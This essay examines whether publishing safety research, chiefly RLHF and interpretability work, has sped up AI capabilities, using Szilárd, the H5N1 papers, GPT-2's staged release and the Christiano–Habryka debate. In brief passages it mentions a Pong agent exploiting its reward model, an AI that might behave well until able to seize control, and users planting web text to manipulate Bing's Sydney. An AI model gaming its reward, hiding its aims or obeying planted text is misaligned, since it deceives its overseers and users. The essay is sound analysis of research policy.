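Szilárd's attempt to stop publication on nuclear fission has features of both descriptions. Joliot-Curie refused in 1939, but Szilárd had more success in 1940, with Europe at war. He persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. American journals also began sending fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. German physicists' own measurements made graphite look unsuitable, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

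Szilárd had a particular weapon and enemy in mind, as in a dual-use case. But he wanted to hide basic physics before anyone knew whether a bomb would work, and at first he and a few colleagues decided for themselves what was dangerous. The people he feared were capable scientists with government money, more like a large AI company than a lone terrorist.

Szilárd's case is a poor precedent for slowing a whole technology, though. He also helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in the bomb, so he wanted Germany to progress slowly and the United States to progress quickly. Someone who fears AI from every company wants all of them to slow down, including their own employer.

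The influenza papers of 2011–12 fit the dual-use description much better. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people, so that it passed through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do. In December 2011 an advisory board to the US government recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January the researchers agreed to pause such work.

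Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know the mutations to watch for them in wild birds. Governments also had no ready way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board approved Kawaoka's revised manuscript unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both papers appeared in full within a few months. The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern also in March 2012.

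People feared a specific act, the dangerous details were easy to identify, and an outside board gave advice. Even so, a third of the board voted against releasing one of the papers. Nobody on either side thought faster progress in virology would itself be harmful.

### The staged release of GPT-2

AI researchers had a similar dispute about misuse in 2019. On 14 February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). The model had learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

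OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but expected that withholding it would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss what such models would mean. It called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

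Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was trying to attract publicity. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they also complained that the decision damaged norms of openness and made the work harder to replicate and verify. LeCun joked in a tweet that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies (The Next Web, *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator?*).

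EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks and no rigorous assessment. It argued that outsiders couldn't study those risks without the model, while powerful groups could build their own, and it wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparisons with Photoshop were misguided, because faking media had never been so easy and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

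In May OpenAI adopted a plan to release larger versions in stages:

| Month in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between stages, OpenAI watched websites and forums for misuse. It also shared the larger versions with four research institutions, which studied questions such as how terrorists might use the model and whether software could detect text it had written. These partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

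Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions. Two master's students at Brown University published one in August, partly to show how easy it was. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later ran Conjecture, planned to publish another but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that in public forums OpenAI had found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. It concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than OpenAI had thought, but warned that OpenAI couldn't easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. By November other groups had released larger models. OpenAI still released the full GPT-2, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* explained that this was to give the field a complete test of staged release.

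The result could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the full model was never very dangerous. Reactions in August were also divided. MIT Technology Review quoted Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, calling the staged release "a useful experiment", while other researchers said the replicas had made it pointless. A staged release also depends on keeping control of the model. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

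To someone worried about faster AI progress, OpenAI withheld the wrong things. A spammer needs a working model, but a rival company can train its own once it knows the investment is worthwhile. In its announcement, OpenAI told rivals that GPT-2 was essentially its predecessor with more than ten times the parameters and data, and that it expected further gains from more computing power. OpenAI also said that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole. It presented this as an obstacle to preventing misuse, but people who fear advanced AI might see the slowdown as a reason to control the research.

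### The Partnership on AI's dinner

In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and research groups, invited AI researchers to a dinner to discuss such decisions. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company that had made a breakthrough with malicious uses, such as generating realistic video or automatically finding software flaws. They had to decide what to do with the paper, code, data and trained model.

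Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, reported that participants doubted a review could suppress a result for good, because another laboratory might publish it within months or years. They suggested considering delay instead, and asking what defences people could prepare in the meantime. Many also thought misuse was easier to prevent when designing a project than after finishing it, which is close to Casper's advice.

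A survey of 20 researchers afterwards found three significant groups. One thought openness was best in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and the third favoured sharing within trusted groups. The survey had no option for keeping results inside one organisation, as MIRI does. Participants agreed that if the field restricted openness, everyone should follow the same norms. Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific and gave no numbers for the three groups, so the survey shows only that opinion was divided.

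A company that delays publishing a method for faking video achieves nothing unless someone uses the time to prepare a defence. With spillover, the harm is that dangerous AI arrives too soon, so delay is valuable even if nobody prepares a defence, as long as safety research continues.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that people on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker and then publishes. The maker can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, so publication tends to help defenders.

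Vulnerabilities are harder to fix when AI imitates people. Criminals once used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change.

Shevlane and Dafoe's model compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. A publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't otherwise have had it. For it to help defenders, the same two conditions must hold, but enough people must also be working on a solution, an effective solution must exist, and everyone must be able to adopt it at reasonable cost. The design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't meet these further conditions, because it helps a country make a bomb but not build a better shelter.

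The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Some invented numbers show how it works, assuming that anyone who could find a result could also apply it:

| | Chance of being able to apply it | Chance of finding it alone | Difference made by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
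| Small expert team | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Leading company | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

If the result is so difficult that even the leading company has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it alone, publication raises that company's chance of having it by 95 percentage points.

The form of publication also affects who benefits. Insights mainly help highly skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own. OpenAI likewise thought its staged release would mostly affect people with low or moderate skill and resources.

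Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so research that helps misuse more than it prevents it could still be worth publishing.

### Applying the model to faster progress

The model covers deliberate misuse, and Shevlane and Dafoe set aside wider effects of spreading a technology, such as unemployment and military instability. In an appendix, they suggest extending it to unintended harm by replacing attackers with people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of safety. Someone who fears advanced AI could count a company racing to build stronger AI systems among these people.

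The Goldilocks zone is still useful under this description. Leading companies can apply almost any result, so how much they gain from a paper depends mainly on whether they would have found the result themselves. But the table above covers only whether someone ever gets the knowledge, while spillover depends on how soon they get it. In the table, a company that is certain to find a method within a year gains nothing from the paper, yet publishing the method now could bring dangerous systems up to a year closer.

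The comparison between attackers and defenders is harder to apply to AI safety research, because the attackers and defenders are often the same people. A researcher can privately warn a bank that criminals could fake its chief executive's voice without also informing the criminals. But an AI company that wants to make its models safer is usually trying to make them more capable too. If a researcher gives it a method that does both, even privately, the company can use the method for both.

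The remedy differs as well. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could delay publishing a technology with a dangerous defect until someone has fixed the defect. A training method that makes models more capable has no such defect, since it does what its users want. The only equivalent is to wait until someone knows how to make the stronger models safe, which could take decades.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons this way, the field publishes results it could have withheld, so they tell researchers to make the decision they would want the entire field to make. This challenges the view that safety researchers in mainstream machine learning needn't worry about advances that others would make within six months.

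But the rule assumes that the field might follow it. Most of the people who could make the same advance don't think faster progress is harmful and have no reason to cooperate. The rule makes more sense for interpretability, where many of the people likely to make the next discovery are worried about faster progress.

### Dual-use review of AI research since 2024

The US government has tried to extend its oversight of biological research to some AI research. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) encouraged institutions to review computer models, including AI models, that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous new pathogen or toxin. Reviewers would decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share its results and data responsibly. This part of the policy was voluntary and applied regardless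 of who funded the research.

The 2026 policy, which replaced it, does not prohibit purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. A biologist may therefore use AI to design a more dangerous virus, but can't use federal money to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observed that the policy does not completely ban using AI in hazardous biological projects. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

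The 2026 policy uses Bostrom's term "information hazard". Such a hazard can count among the serious consequences that make an experiment "dangerous", but only if the experiment involves a biological agent. A paper that helps companies train stronger language models would not qualify, even if it greatly sped up AI progress.

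## Whether publishing RLHF sped up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed case of safety research that may have advanced capabilities. Researchers who were worried about advanced AI did much of the early work and published it from 2017. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT brought powerful AI two to four months closer and credited most of its success to RLHF. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, guessed that his own work in those years brought powerful AI a few days closer.

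### Learning from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to repeat the actions that earned it. In a video game, the reward can be the score. But nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is, and paying people to score every attempt would be far too expensive, because a program may need thousands of hours of practice.

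Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, solved this by fitting a reward model to people's comparisons. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model gives the clips total scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the method assumes that the chance of the person preferring the first clip is

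exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

If two clips have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first clip scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the program learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly, and people compare clips of the program's latest behaviour.

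On eight simulated robotics tasks, the program trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula.

The experiments also produced the kind of failure that safety researchers wanted to study. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. It was maximising the reward model's score, which didn't accurately reflect what people wanted.

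The method's low cost was probably the most important result for anyone hoping to use it. One Atari experiment took about $25 of computing and about $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage. But the idea wasn't new. Christiano and colleagues cited ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues' 2012 and 2014 papers. Their main contribution was making this approach work with large neural networks and much harder tasks.

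### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages, so it often continued a request instead of answering it. The team hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
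2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model learned to predict these choices.
3. The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 prompts and learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

If the model chases the reward model's score too hard, it finds strange answers that the reward model overrates. Step 3 therefore maximised

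*r* − *β* log(*p*/*p*₀),

where *r* is the answer's score, *p* is the probability that the model now gives this answer, *p*₀ is the probability that the model from step 1 would have given it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely must earn an extra 2.3*β* points to be worthwhile.

Ouyang and colleagues called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The largest version did better still:

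| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) compared with | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |

On tasks that required using only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

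These preferences don't mean that the small model knew more than the large one. RLHF lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation until the team mixed some of GPT-3's original training text back in. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend judging spillover by general ability, and by that measure RLHF had almost none. But many customers would have swapped GPT-3 for a model a hundredth of its size that did what they asked. If RLHF sped up AI at this stage, it did so mainly by making existing abilities easier to use and sell.

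### Christiano's defence

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that RLHF had so far had little effect on anyone's revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but said its growing importance also made it more certain that someone else would have developed it. He also made the headcount argument that safety researchers were too few to cause much of the field's progress by accident.

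He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough to make very capable systems safe. People can't reliably judge every action of such a system, and it might behave well until it was able to seize control. He wanted to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. These also require a model to learn from expensive human judgements, so he thought researchers had to get the basic method working first. It is also hard to interest people in the subtle failures of a technique nobody has built.

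The weak point in this defence is that the remedies took longer to become useful than Christiano had hoped. He admitted that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with a fairly small version of GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the required model size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on research that worked on smaller models. He considered this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact.

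One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. If his team brought RLHF forward by a year, safety researchers had an extra year to study its failures, but companies also had an extra year to sell better products. His defence therefore depends on RLHF having had little commercial value in that extra time.

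He also argued that delaying RLHF would have achieved less than it seemed. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models, and progress would have sped up abruptly once they noticed what the models could do. He thought safety work would be most effective when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so an early delay followed by a sudden rush would gain little. That argument won't persuade someone who agrees with Soares that alignment needs decades of sequential work, because an early year is as useful for that work as a late one.

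Christiano thought it unwise to try to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He also said RLHF didn't seem to add to the abilities that make AI dangerous. By contrast, Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that superintelligent AI would be dangerous mainly because of the raw power it confers, even if it never escapes human control, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. On that view, making a model obedient does little to remove the danger, and may add to it by making the model's power easier to use.

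Christiano accepted that his work had sped up AI a little. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had sped it up most, but not the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent. 0.3 per cent of the four years from 2017 to 2020 is about four days, which fits his estimate. He thought there was a better argument that some safety researchers had done harm by helping to train large language models at all.

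### How much ChatGPT was worth

Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone had been equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. GPT-3 was about two and a half years old when ChatGPT appeared (Habryka wrote one and a half), and he said that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which employed many former OpenAI staff. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow among the systems that used RLHF, which seems to make DeepMind a counterexample. But Sparrow is poor evidence that a company with no connection to Christiano's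 group would have developed RLHF by then, because DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models, later moved to DeepMind.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT's success had several other causes. OpenAI had designed it for conversation with ordinary users instead of software developers, and had made it very easy to try. The underlying model had improved since GPT-3, and few people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought the public would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that if every equally important event were credited with $10 billion, the sum would far exceed the total variation in AI investment.

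Christiano acknowledged that this last objection was partly mistaken. The variances of independent causes add up, and variance is the square of the typical deviation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Much of the disagreement disappeared when Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, including internal spending at companies like Google. He put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made ChatGPT's share 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. Another commenter thought the total was badly inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. The $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT would then be a fifth of their spending, which would make Habryka's claim more dramatic but harder to believe.

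The two men then estimated the effect on timing:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF | Little, since supervised training would have had a very similar effect | At least half |

Habryka's estimate was higher because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards building very general AI than most AI investment does, perhaps making each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also allowed for the possibility that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies. A few days later, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January.

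Together, Habryka's original figures imply that RLHF sped up AI by at least four to eight weeks, unless somebody else would soon have built an equally successful chatbot. Christiano's figures imply a much smaller speedup, perhaps a few days. Neither man derived his numbers from data, and Christiano said he hadn't thought about his very much. They disagree most about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, and there is some evidence about that.

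### Whether supervised training would have done as well

Christiano thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success with a model trained to imitate good conversations. Habryka thought writing enough of these conversations would have taken much more work. He also thought it would have been harder to stop such a model from making controversial remarks, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano suspected that earlier chatbots had failed mostly because the models behind them were much weaker.

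The InstructGPT experiments support Habryka on this point, though not decisively. Contractors preferred InstructGPT, which used the full method, to a model with supervised training alone 73 per cent of the time, a lead of one point in the formula for comparisons. They preferred it to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, a lead of about 1.7 points. If the formula is right, more than half of the improvement came after the supervised stage. But the formula fits these results poorly, because it also implies that supervised training was slightly worse than giving GPT-3 a good prompt, whereas Ouyang and colleagues ranked supervised training higher.

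The comparison also wasn't equal in human effort, because InstructGPT was trained on rankings in addition to the written answers used for the supervised model. Spending the money for those rankings on more or better answers might have narrowed the gap. The quality of the examples mattered, since versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained on two large public collections of language tasks did worse than the one trained on contractors' answers.

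Christiano's evidence came from two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. But one commenter who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT much better from its first day.

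Comparing these two models doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either. OpenAI said that models trained by the same method might have used different data, and it might also have improved text-davinci-003 in other ways. The older model had also learned from human feedback in a looser sense, because its training examples included the answers that reviewers had rated highest. So the comparison shows at most what reinforcement learning adds to training on those answers, and it gives little evidence of how a model would do without any human ratings.

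In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that users came to know by its internal name, Sydney. It soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on conversations without using RLHF. Habryka saw Sydney as a test of Christiano's claim. He called it economically unviable and concluded that RLHF was what had made a chatbot viable as a product.

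But one commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although those models were also trained without RLHF. That suggests Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted text online to influence it. Habryka accepted that poor data might explain Sydney's behavior, but offered to bet that with more supervised training alone, the chatbot would still fail much more disastrously than ChatGPT.

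Branwen argued more generally, in Habryka's favour, that average scores on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it embarrass its owner. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right about RLHF's effect on the typical answer and Habryka right about its effect on the product, because a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries most about its worst answers.

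### Training methods after ChatGPT

Later research has made the reinforcement learning look less essential than the human judgements. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several methods that don't need a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same formula for human choices but trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, from 2024, replaces comparisons with a label that marks each answer as desirable or undesirable.

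These methods support Christiano's view that there were other ways to get a similar result. But all of them learn from people's judgements of a model's answers, and their inventors already knew that RLHF worked. So the methods can't show how well companies would have managed by imitation alone, or how long companies would have taken to find an alternative if nobody had demonstrated RLHF.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This extends a model's abilities more directly than early RLHF did, because it rewards correct answers rather than answers people prefer. It doesn't depend on the 2017 paper's main idea, since no human has to compare outputs. Christiano and colleagues noted in that paper that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on tasks with a well-specified reward.

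Still, RLHF gave companies early practice running reinforcement learning on large language models, and Irving's team at OpenAI had to build a lot of software for it. If that experience helped companies train models to solve harder problems, RLHF advanced AI capabilities more than either Christiano or Habryka allowed for in early 2023, when they were arguing about investment. How much it helped is unclear, because companies had strong reasons to try reinforcement learning on such problems anyway.

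### Doing the research and publishing it

Most of the exchange between Christiano and Habryka concerns the decisions to develop RLHF and to release ChatGPT. Withholding the papers would not have prevented either, because OpenAI's staff would still have known the method. Christiano said that ChatGPT was built by the team of John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and the podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) also credits him with leading its creation. Christiano thought Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would obviously have done this or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. That is a reason to persuade colleagues not to do the work, whether or not OpenAI published it.

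Publication could have sped up AI only by helping people outside OpenAI. The InstructGPT paper, published in March 2022, gave the number of prompts, the size of the reward model and a remedy for the lower test scores. Any large company could have used this information in the eight months before ChatGPT was released. But by Habryka's account, ChatGPT's success set off the race between Google and Microsoft. The product apparently did much more than the paper to convince them that chatbots were worth the investment.

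Publishing the RLHF method must have saved rivals some time once they wanted to catch up. But they could also have learned it from people who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and DeepMind, so keeping it secret would have meant stopping those people from sharing it as well as withholding the papers. Christiano thought it unrealistic to hope that nobody would use RLHF because nobody had thought of it, and the ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings support his view.

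An experiment could still settle part of the dispute. OpenAI could take the model behind the original ChatGPT, spend the whole budget for human labour on example conversations, and have people compare the result with the chatbot it released and try to provoke both. But it can't repeat the launch with a public that has never used a good chatbot, so nobody can find out how much of the investment would have come anyway, or how much later it would have come.

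## Whether interpretability research has made AI more capable

Interpretability research mostly produces knowledge about how networks work, which somebody still has to turn into a better model, whereas RLHF gave companies a training method they could use directly. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways interpretability research could advance capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it more capable, a discovery might suggest a new design, or a tool might help engineers test changes faster. In April 2023 they knew of no example of the first. The two capabilities papers they knew of were examples of the second, and their authors had confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation.

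### Induction heads

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, components called attention heads let each token draw information from earlier ones. Some heads help the model copy earlier text, so if a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again, the model predicts "Curie".

Barez and colleagues explain that this takes two kinds of head in different layers. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "Curie" carries information about "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, the induction head finds the token with that information, "Curie", and copies it. These two kinds of head are enough in a small two-layer, attention-only model. Larger models use a more complicated version of the same principle.

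In March 2022, Anthropic researchers suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most "in-context learning", a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given. The researchers counted heads that match similar tokens as well as those that match identical ones. Induction heads appeared at the same point in training that in-context learning suddenly improved, and switching them off in small models weakened it. The researchers called their evidence for large models preliminary and indirect.

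### What H3 and Hyena gained

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A text 32 times as long needs about 1,000 times as much. State space models avoid most of this computation by keeping a running summary of the earlier text, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at predicting language.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two artificial tasks to find out why state space models did worse than transformers at language modeling. In the induction-head task, taken from Anthropic's work, a model reads a string of tokens containing a special symbol. When the symbol appears again at the end, the model has to recall what followed it the first time. Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly.

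Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs were poor at recalling what came after a particular event and at comparing distant tokens, so they built a new layer, H3, to do both. One part of H3 stores recent tokens, and another can hold information for the rest of the text. The layer compares tokens by multiplying signals together.

| Design | Score on the induction-head task | Perplexity on web text |
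|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 |

The task scores come from tiny two-layer models, and the perplexities come from models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

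H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers did better than the transformer, at 19.6. But a hybrid that used Gated State Spaces instead of H3 did nearly as well, at 19.8. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore came from mixing state space layers with attention, and little from the design that induction heads had inspired. The hybrids also generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers, but this speed came from the running summary, which state space models had before H3.

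Fu and colleagues might have found the weakness without Anthropic's paper, because their second task also showed it and came from earlier research. That task, associative recall, requires a model to remember which value went with which key. Attention scored 100 per cent, S4D 86 per cent and Gated State Spaces 78 per cent, a smaller gap than on the induction-head task.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended these tasks and used them to develop another replacement for attention. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less training computation. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention. Poli and colleagues said their tasks were grounded in work on mechanistic interpretability. As *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* points out, they also thanked several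 researchers for inspiration, including Nanda. In April 2023, Nanda wrote that he would be "pretty surprised" if his work on grokking were directly useful for capabilities. The acknowledgement suggests that it is hard to predict who will find a result useful, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

There is little published evidence that these designs matter in 2026. Tri Dao, one of H3's creators, continued this line of research, co-writing further papers on state space models in 2023 and 2024. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that handle up to 131,072 tokens with attention in every layer. In alternate layers, attention covers only the most recent 128 tokens, which saves computation. OpenAI therefore didn't need to replace attention to handle long texts. The largest AI companies seldom describe the designs of their best models, so H3 or Hyena may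 have influenced some of them without outsiders knowing.

### Attention sinks

A second line of analysis has clearly reached the models that companies release. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted chatbots to keep working through very long conversations. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but a model's predictions become much worse as soon as the first few tokens are dropped. When Meta's Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40.

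The first tokens didn't matter because of their meaning. When the researchers replaced them with four line breaks, the perplexity was still only 5.60. The explanation lies in softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores into shares of attention. If the scores are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, token *i* gets the share

exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + … + exp(*x*ₙ)).

A head's attention shares always add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Models learn to put it on the first tokens, which every later token can attend to. Xiao and colleagues called these tokens "attention sinks". Deleting them removes a large part of the softmax denominator and distorts every other share.

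"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" showed that models could process four million tokens without their performance collapsing if they always kept the sinks, the first few tokens of the text, in memory. This method ran up to 22 times as fast as the only workable alternative, which repeatedly recalculates everything in the window of recent text. Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA had all added it to their software by January 2024. But the models still couldn't use anything they had dropped from memory, so they didn't become better at understanding long texts.

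Another remedy, which Evan Miller had proposed, adds 1 to the softmax denominator. Suppose three tokens all score −5, meaning none is relevant. Ordinary softmax gives each a third of the attention. With the extra 1, they get about 2 per cent in total, so the head has almost no effect.

OpenAI put a version of this into its two models in August 2025. Each attention head learns the number it adds to the denominator instead of always adding 1. OpenAI called this "similar to" off-by-one attention and attention sinks, and cited work on both. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a first-hand history of the discovery, makes the stronger claim that OpenAI explicitly attributed the feature to the lab's work.

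OpenAI's description gives no figure for how much the feature improved the models. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) says the feature reportedly made training more stable. It may not have removed the underlying behavior, since *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the models still rely on unusually large internal values at the first token.

Better measurements exist for a different change from the same year. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that can turn down each head's output after it has gathered information. They compared this with ordinary ways of enlarging a model of 15 billion parameters:

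| Change | Parameters added | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.79 |
| More key-value heads | 50 million | 59.78 |
| More expert subnetworks | 400 million | 58.84 |
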